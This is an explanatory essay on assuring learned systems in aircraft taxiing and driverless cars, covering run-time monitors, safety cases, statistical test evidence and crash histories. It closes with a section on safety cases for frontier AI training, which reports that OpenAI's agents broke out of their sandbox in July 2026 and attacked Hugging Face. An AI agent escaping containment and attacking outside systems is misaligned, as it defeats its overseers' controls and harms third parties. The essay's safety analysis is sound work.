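Suppose a learned function leaves its safe envelope once in 1,000 hours. Each time, the monitor and recovery function have to act, and together they fail once in 10,000 such demands. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the hazard rate is

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per hour.

This would meet the airliner limit for a hazardous failure, though it is a hundred times too high for a catastrophic one.

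The arrangement also makes testing practical. By the rule of three, showing a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour directly takes 30 million hours without a failure. Testing the parts separately takes 3,000 hours in which the network stays within its envelope, plus 30,000 demands handled correctly by the monitor and recovery function. A simulator that runs one demand a minute would get through the demands in about three weeks.

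Now suppose that the network and the monitor get the aircraft's position from the same sensor. Once in 100,000 hours, it gives a wrong but plausible position, so the network steers the aircraft out of its envelope while the monitor still receives a safe reading. These failures bypass the protection completely:

10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁵ ≈ 10⁻⁵ per hour.

| Arrangement | Hazard rate per hour |
|---|---|
| Separate sensors | 10⁻⁷ |
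| Separate sensors, network ten times worse | 10⁻⁶ |
| Separate sensors, monitor and recovery ten times better | 10⁻⁸ |
| Shared sensor | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Shared sensor, monitor and recovery ten times better | About 10⁻⁵ |

Improving the monitor's software makes almost no difference when the sensor is shared, so the designers need a second source of position or a check in the input manager that can recognise the wrong reading. The table also supports ASTM's advice not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function, because a worse network raises the hazard rate in proportion.

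Separate sensors do not guarantee independence either. If the simulated demands are all slow drifts to one side but the real network swerves, the figure of one failure in 10,000 applies to an easier task than the monitor's task in service.

### A network that steers along a runway

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded tests of run-time assurance on a learned component through its Assured Autonomy programme. Boeing supplied the component, an experimental neural network called TaxiNet that helps an aircraft follow the centreline of a runway. TaxiNet uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading relative to it. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer.

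*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a centreline-tracking network of this kind with more than two million learned parameters, about 150 times as many as a single ACAS Xu network. Boeing's main requirement for TaxiNet was to keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020).

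It is hard to guess what will mislead such a network. *Formal Analysis and Redesign* reports that tyre marks drawn on a simulated runway had a negligible effect. But *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) describes a run in which the network took the aircraft off the runway, and covering an ordinary runway marking with a patch prevented this. A monitor that measures the aircraft's position responds to drift whatever the cause, so its designers do not have to anticipate what will mislead the network.

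Cofer, who works at the aerospace company Collins, describes four monitors that his team added:

| Monitor | Method | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up GPS velocity to track the distance from the centreline | Small errors accumulate |
| Computer vision | Finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection | The line must be visible |
| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations | Errors accumulate quickly |
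| Confidence | Checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data | Does not measure position |

A selector continually chooses the monitor with the most reliable estimate. A contingency manager then lets the aircraft continue normally, slows it down or stops it. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway. The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that they were correct.

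To test the monitors, the team needed a network that would fail, so they trained one only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. In a second demonstration, at noon, they used a network trained only on afternoon images. The monitors intervened both times and kept the aircraft safe.

Testing the monitors with a deliberately bad network is sensible because a good one would rarely trigger them. The test shows that the arrangement can handle at least one serious kind of defect. But a few demonstrations can't support a figure such as one failure in 10,000 demands, and the wrong lighting is only one of many possible causes of error.

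*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes how the team later applied the method to collision avoidance. A network and a conventional backup each planned a route around another aircraft, and the run-time assurance system predicted whether each route would keep the two aircraft far enough apart before choosing one. The tests again included an intentionally defective network. The design located the other aircraft from its radio broadcasts, so it would need another sensor to handle an aircraft that was not broadcasting.

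### Monitors that depend on one another

The three taxiing monitors share information, so their position estimates are not independent. The vision monitor's estimate resets the GPS position, and the inertial monitor starts from the better of the GPS and vision estimates. If the vision monitor mistakes the edge of the pavement for the centreline, all three could soon give the same wrong position.

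The resets are there for a good reason. If an accelerometer reads 0.01 metres per second squared too high, the error in position after t seconds is

½ × 0.01 × t²,

which reaches 1.5 metres in 17 seconds and 18 metres in a minute. Without a recent starting point, the inertial monitor would soon be useless. The designers could reduce the danger by rejecting any reset that suddenly moves the estimated position by several metres, but a gradual error might still get through.

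The surroundings can also cause a shared failure. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) examines taxiing at dusk on a wet runway in poor visibility, and lists hidden or obscured centreline markings among the possible causes of leaving the runway. Hidden markings could defeat both the network and the vision monitor, even if each had its own camera. GPS would still work, but only while its accumulated error stayed small.

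### When a monitor can work

For run-time assurance to work, the monitor must be able to measure the unsafe state, there must be enough time to act, and a safe fallback must exist. The F-16 satisfies all three, but some of the other systems do not:

| System | Can a monitor measure the unsafe state? | Is there time to act? | Is there a safe fallback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 near the ground | Yes, from its position and the terrain data | Yes, if the escape starts early enough | Pull up |
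| Taxiing aircraft | Yes, while a reliable position is available | Depends on speed and angle | Stop, unless another aircraft is about to land |
| Infusion pump | It can measure the flow, but not always whether the dose is right | Often | None that suits every patient |
| Retinal screening | No, not without another way to find the missed disease | Usually, if somebody finds the error | Refer the patient to a specialist |

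Some systems can create a fallback by restricting where they operate. Nagarajan and colleagues describe ALAADy, a German study of cargo drones that fly over unpopulated areas. If the drone leaves its permitted area, the trusted part ends the flight before it can reach people. Crashing is an acceptable fallback for these drones but would not be for an aircraft with passengers.

A learned component is hardest to monitor when it is the only source of perception. Suppose the taxiing aircraft also relies on its camera network to detect vehicles on the runway. GPS can show the aircraft's position but not a fuel truck's. If the network misses the truck, its output is the same as for an empty runway, so nothing triggers the monitor to stop the aircraft.

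A second network could check the first, but it might miss the same truck, and someone would have to show that it was safe too. Fenn and colleagues note that many monitors for unfamiliar inputs are themselves learned. Errors on familiar-looking inputs are even harder to monitor, because nobody knows in advance what to look for. Fenn and colleagues also discuss an objection from Jha and colleagues, who expect the main system to have better perception than any separate monitor and would therefore give both the same sensor inputs. That could improve the monitor's perception, but it brings back the problem of the shared sensor.

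A radar with a simple rule to stop for any large object ahead would be easier to trust. The network would no longer be the only source of perception, although the radar might stop the aircraft for harmless objects. Another option is to make the network's uncertainty explicit. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), which uses taxiing as a case study, the perception component gives a set of possible positions that should include the true one with a chosen probability. The shield then allows only actions that are safe for every position in the set. If that probability is 99% and the camera takes ten images a second, the true position falls outside the set about once every ten seconds. The 99% holds only if the images in service resemble those used to calibrate the method.

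Existing development rules are also stricter about the untrusted part than ASTM's standard. According to Fenn and colleagues, when the trusted parts need level A, the learned function must still reach at least level C. The monitor must also detect every failure of the learned function in all operating conditions, and no such failure may disable the monitor. Separating the monitor from the learned function could meet the last requirement, but in 2023 Fenn and colleagues thought it unclear whether the other two were feasible. A few learned systems can now reach level C, but detecting every failure remains possible only for some functions. For example, a monitor with reliable position data can catch any steering error that takes the aircraft too far from the centreline, but to catch every truck the learned function misses, it would have to detect trucks itself.

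## Safety cases for driverless cars

A driverless car relies on learned components to find the people and vehicles around it, and a simple monitor cannot check the results. Unlike the ACAS Xu researchers, its developers also have no table of right answers to compare the network's outputs with. Some companies have put such cars on public roads anyway, and have defended the decision with test miles, written arguments and crash statistics.

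### Counting miles

The most direct evidence would be a long record of driving without killing anyone. In 2016 two researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how long. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, took human drivers as the standard. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the rate they used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, supporting that rate with 95% confidence takes

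3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

Driving that distance without a death would show only that the car is probably no worse than the average human driver. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, or driving 8.8 billion miles at the human rate, which would take the same 100 cars 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale.

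A commercial fleet covers the distance much faster. If 3,000 cars each drive 150 miles a day, they reach 275 million miles in about 20 months. But passengers and pedestrians bear the risk in the meantime, and the developer will probably update the software many times, so no single version will have driven the whole distance.

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same calculation for injuries gives only about 4 million miles. Driving that far before a large launch is practical, but the result doesn't establish the death rate, because a cautious car could avoid most low-speed collisions and still fail to detect a pedestrian on a fast, dark road.

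### What prior confidence is worth

Littlewood and Strigini showed that nearly all confidence in a very low failure rate has to come from sources other than testing. Conservative Bayesian inference, which researchers at City, University of London helped to develop, is a way to calculate how much testing those other sources can replace.

An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and few engineers could justify so many numbers. The conservative version needs only one or two statements, such as "we are 90% sure that the rate is below this value", and then uses the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with those statements.

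Suppose the developers are 90% sure, before any test driving, that their car causes deaths at no more than a tenth of the human rate. Call the human rate p, the lower rate ε and the prior confidence θ. The least favourable assumption puts the whole 90% exactly at ε and the other 10% just above p, because a car barely worse than a human is the hardest kind of unsafe car to expose. A car with death rate ε has a chance of e^(−εn) of driving n miles without a death. After such a record, the confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human is

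θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)).

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε) = ln(19 × 0.1/0.9) / (0.981 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 76 million miles,

a little over a quarter of the original figure. The result is very sensitive to θ:

| Prior confidence that the car is ten times safer than a human | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
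| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | None |

With 50% prior confidence, the method requires more test miles than Kalra and Paddock calculated, because it makes the most pessimistic assumption about the remaining 50%. It requires no test driving when prior confidence is 95%, which shows how much the conclusion can depend on the prior.

The main objection is therefore that developers must defend the prior as carefully as the test. If they claim 90% prior confidence but the evidence justifies only 50%, 76 million miles without a death leave them 68% confident rather than 95%. They cannot establish the 90% by driving either, since that would take about 2.1 billion miles without a death.

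In a report for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe a proposal to build up the prior from work at each stage of development, such as proofs about a network's robustness, and then update it with the car's record on the road. This is sensible, but it still requires turning a proof about small changes to an image into a probability about deaths per mile. The method shows how large that step is, but the safety case has to justify it.

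### The argument for a pedestrian detector

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, published by the University of York (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), gives a procedure for writing the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. The procedure has six stages, each of which ends with a piece of written argument. Many of the examples concern a network that finds pedestrians in camera images.

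The first stage defines what the network must do for the car. For example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing and locate them correctly. At 30 miles per hour, the car covers 50 metres in 3.7 seconds. If it needs 15 metres to brake, it has about 2.6 seconds to recognise the person and react. The requirement isn't specific to neural networks, so it would apply equally to radar. If a radar shares the task, the network may need less assurance.

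In the second stage, engineers translate this into requirements that they can test on a network. Two examples are locating a person to within 5 pixels and detecting whether anyone is in the area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. For a camera with 2,000 pixels across a 60-degree view, 5 pixels at 50 metres is about 14 centimetres, which seems close enough for braking. A detector that never reported anyone could meet the second requirement, because it would be 95% accurate if only 5% of the test images contained a person. Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single measure, and a separate limit on missed pedestrians would rule out such a detector. They also require robustness, for example to different lighting and any pose.

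The third stage covers the data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Pictures taken from above the road are not relevant to a camera on a car. For completeness, engineers look for missing combinations of conditions, as with the refuelling images. Hawkins and colleagues do this for road signs, with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, or 392 combinations for each sign. The same grid for adults and children would have 784 combinations. Accuracy depends on the labels, so the people who draw them need a rule for labelling someone half hidden behind a van.

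Some gaps in the data will remain. Nobody can ethically collect footage of small children running in front of fast cars, so developers have to use simulation or explain why the gap is tolerable. They also have to justify gaps in existing datasets, such as a collection of pedestrian videos that includes many poses but few types of crossing.

Under AMLAS, developers do not see the final test data, as Durand and colleagues recommended for aircraft. A different team gathers these data to try to make the network fail, concentrating on difficult combinations such as fog, ice and an oncoming car on the wrong side of the road.

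Training is the fourth stage. The developers record why they chose a type of network, its settings and the final version. If a version fails more often in bright sunlight, they may have to collect more sunny images, because they cannot fix the problem by correcting a line of code. Choosing between versions also affects safety, since one may be better at finding cyclists and another at finding pedestrians. The right compromise may differ between a city and a country road.

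The fifth stage is verification by people sufficiently independent of the developers. They can add increasing blur to the images until the detector fails, to find how much dirt on the lens it tolerates. They can also prove mathematically that an output stays the same when each pixel changes by less than 0.06, but this reveals little about how the detector performs in rain. Hawkins and colleagues require a written justification that any property proved this way represents the original safety requirement. The ACAS Xu proofs needed the same justification.

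In the last stage, engineers install the network in the car and plan for its mistakes. If the network recognises a pedestrian in only 80% of frames, a majority vote over five frames would be right 94% of the time, provided the errors were independent. If a person disappears from the images for a moment, the car can assume they are still there. The car also has to check the assumptions made in earlier stages. In one example, the developers assumed daylight, so the car measures the light and hands control to a human driver when it gets too dark.

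A driverless car has nobody to hand control to. AMLAS assumes that the requirements from the first stage are correct and leaves the safety case for the whole car to prove it. A detector could therefore meet every requirement about people near crossings while having no requirement for people who cross elsewhere.

### From the detector to the car

York's companion guidance, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), deals with the whole vehicle. The July 2026 version updates a method first issued in 2022. The method begins with the operating domain, where the level of detail matters. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, "people" is too broad a category because children behave differently from adults.

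Engineers then list the scenarios that can occur within the domain. Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list them all for a city street. The dangerous ones are those within the approved domain that nobody has thought of, because nobody will have designed a protection against them. Comparing the list with recordings from cars in service can reduce the number of missed scenarios.

SACE describes a hazard as a combination of a scenario, a state of the surroundings and a decision by the car. Turning right, for example, becomes hazardous when the car would cross a cycle lane with a cyclist alongside. This definition includes dangers that a list of component failures would miss, since the car may make the wrong decision even when every component is working as designed.

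The safety case must also cover what happens outside the domain. The car has to recognise the boundary, cross it safely and have a plan for reducing the risk once outside. If fog forms mid-journey, the car might slow down and look for a place to stop. Stopping in a traffic lane could be more dangerous than continuing slowly, so the safety case needs evidence that the plan reduces the risk.

SACE takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given and covers the car only until it enters service. UL 4600, a standard from the American safety organisation UL, covers the vehicle's whole life, including maintenance and updates. UL first published it in 2020 and released the third edition in 2023. The standard lists topics that a safety case must address and calls for independent assessment, but it doesn't set a number of test miles or an acceptable death rate.

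Its most useful addition is the safety performance indicator, a measurement that tests a claim in the safety case while the cars are in use. Suppose the case claims that, at most once every 10,000 miles, a car will have to brake hard for a pedestrian it noticed late. If this happens once every 2,000 miles across the fleet, the claim is false, and the company can find out before anyone gets hurt. However, the measurement only works if it detects the event, and a car that never notices the pedestrian will not record a late reaction.

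### Recording the doubts

The templates that Bloomfield and colleagues wrote for Dstl include reasons why a claim might be wrong, called defeaters. If the claim is that the detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000, a trial at dusk in which it missed five in 1,000 would be a rebutting defeater, a reason to think the claim is false. The discovery that every person in the trials was an adult would be an undercutting defeater, because it would make the trials weaker evidence for the claim without showing that the claim is false.

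The authors of a safety case record each doubt beside the claim it threatens, as Boeing could have done with its 2012 simulator result. The templates list doubts about a learned sensor, including these:

| Doubt | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Trials leave out critical situations | Inject faults based on known incidents; study which cases the tests cover |
| The simulation is not realistic enough | Use several simulators of different quality; run focused trials of the difficult parts |
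| The data do not represent the real world | Justify how the team collected them; compare them with test results |
| Conditions change over time | Keep collecting data and reassess regularly |
| Performance scores do not measure safety | Justify the link and tie the scores to the hazard analysis |

One doubt is that measures of a network's performance are hard to compare and combine, and Bloomfield and colleagues answer it only with a call for further research. Their example claims illustrate the difficulty. If two cameras each detect 85% of vehicles, the chance that both miss the same vehicle is about 2% only if their failures are independent, and fog would affect both cameras.

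In another example, a human took over from the car 110 times in 1.4 million miles. These takeovers, called disengagements, support the claim that the car has at most 89 crashes per million miles, compared with about two for ordinary American cars. The bound is too loose to show whether the car is safe or dangerous, because a disengagement is a very indirect sign of a crash.

The templates draw on Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who want assessors to keep looking for defeaters until no remaining doubt could realistically change the decision. This is stricter than collecting favourable evidence, and it addresses part of Leveson's complaint about confirmation bias. But nobody can prove that a list of doubts is complete, and a company can fill one with doubts that are easy to resolve, so the list could become as much of a formality as the Nimrod's hazard log.

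### Two collisions

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise the car. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour and was roughly 110 metres away from her at that point. Hard braking would have stopped it in about 30 metres.

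Uber's software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing, and the nearest one was more than 100 metres away. When the software finally detected the emergency, it delayed its response for a second to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving.

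That left the operator as the last protection, and she had been looking at her phone. The Board named her inattention as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators. The company had reduced the crew from two people to one and had no formal safety plan. A safety case would at least have required Uber to claim that one person can stay alert through hours of uneventful driving, a claim that is easy to doubt. Uber published a framework for safety cases the following year.

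More collision-free miles would have been poor evidence that this hazard was absent, because attentive operators could have hidden the fault by braking in time. The AMLAS advice to keep tracking a person who briefly disappears from view addresses a closely related error. A SACE analysis could have exposed the missing requirement if it had included people who cross between junctions.

The second collision, in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, involved a car with nobody at the wheel. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the robotaxi pulled over, as its designers intended after a side impact, and dragged her about 20 feet.

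The manoeuvre that worsened her injuries was a fallback. Moving out of traffic is usually safer than blocking a lane, but not when a person is under the car. In SACE's terms, the hazard combines a recent collision, a person out of the sensors' clear view, and a decision to move. Each part is foreseeable, but an analyst might easily have failed to consider them together. Cruise later recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would remain stationary after more kinds of collision.

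In meetings with regulators the next day, Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. A better safety case could have helped Cruise address the hazard, but it would not have made the staff more candid.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, published its approach to safety cases in March 2023. The company argues that its cars present no unreasonable risk, and sorts hazards by whether they come from the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour or its operation in service. The publication explains how Waymo builds the argument but does not include the full evidence for releasing a particular version, so outsiders cannot check most of the individual claims.

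The crash record is open to closer examination because American companies have to report crashes involving automated vehicles to the federal government. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo studied the company's crashes over 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel, up to January 2025. They compared these with crashes by human drivers on ordinary streets in the same cities, adjusting the human baseline for where Waymo's cars drove. They counted crashes regardless of fault.

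Crashes with at least a suspected serious injury were 85% less frequent, with a 95% interval from 39% to 99%. Injury crashes involving pedestrians were 92% less frequent, and those involving cyclists 82%. Waymo later reported on its website a 91% reduction in crashes with serious injuries over 96 million miles, up to June 2025.

This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure people less often than average human drivers in those cities. The human baseline is partly open to dispute because people don't report every injury crash to the police, and the researchers raised the human rate to compensate. If they assumed that 32% of these crashes go unreported when in fact none do, a reduction of 80% would shrink to about 71%, which is still large. A study with the insurer Swiss Re, which used liability claims instead of police reports, also found far fewer claims against Waymo over 25.3 million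 miles. However, Waymo staff took part in both studies, and matching the human average is a lower standard than matching a careful driver, because the average includes drunk and exhausted drivers.

The record provides much less evidence about deaths, because cars as dangerous as the average American driver would have a 54% chance of causing none over 56.7 million miles. Failures are also hard to define. In January 2025, a speeding driver crashed into a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo did nothing wrong, but the human death rate also includes crashes in which one of the drivers was blameless, so a fair comparison can't just leave this one out.

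Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and the main author of UL 4600, has argued that developers have too little data to support claims about deaths, and that a good average safety record does not excuse particular dangerous behaviour. Waymo's trouble with school buses supports his second point. In December 2025 the company recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars because some had driven past stopped buses while children could have been getting on or off. Few such mistakes injure anyone, so they hardly affect crash statistics. A safety case with a specific claim about school buses, and an indicator to test it, could reveal them much earlier.

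### Rules for approval and use

Regulators outside the United States are starting to require this kind of evidence by law. In January 2026 a working party of the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted a draft global regulation on automated driving and sent it to the UN's vehicle rules forum for a vote in June. Under the draft, a manufacturer has to present a safety case, pass an audit of its safety management and undergo tests. After approval, it has to monitor its vehicles and report safety problems.

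Since 2022, EU Regulation 2022/1426 has required manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to show that their vehicles are free of unreasonable risk, to run a safety management system and to report on vehicles in service. When the EU adopted it, approval covered only small series of up to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year.

The regulation also suggests a figure that regulators could accept, one death in 10 million hours of operation. At 25 miles per hour, the rate for human drivers in the United States is about 2.7 deaths in 10 million hours, so the European figure is stricter. Supporting it with driving data alone would take 30 million hours, or 750 million miles, without a death. Manufacturers therefore have to rely on an argument here too, and the figure serves mainly as a target for that argument.

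Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That standard excludes the drunk and exhausted drivers who are included in Waymo's baseline. The Act provides for monitoring in use and for inspectors who investigate incidents, so approval does not depend only on the manufacturer's predictions. The government planned to allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. For trials, a British specification called PAS 1881 already sets out what a safety case should contain.

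### Safety cases for training AI models

Some developers of general-purpose AI now want safety cases for training as well. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any of its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward, may continue. Several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The guidelines do not cover deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company had introduced safety cases by November. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) ties such a case to "a given operational context". A car's developers can specify that context as certain streets,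 speeds and weather, but a general-purpose model's users may give it almost any task. During training, the closest equivalent is the sandbox, the isolated computer environment in which the model runs. This boundary is useful only if the model cannot cross it, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Car developers can also draw on a century of crashes to start a list of hazards. AI developers have no agreed list, and OpenAI acknowledges that new complexity emerges at each level of capability, so a list adequate for one model may be incomplete for the next.
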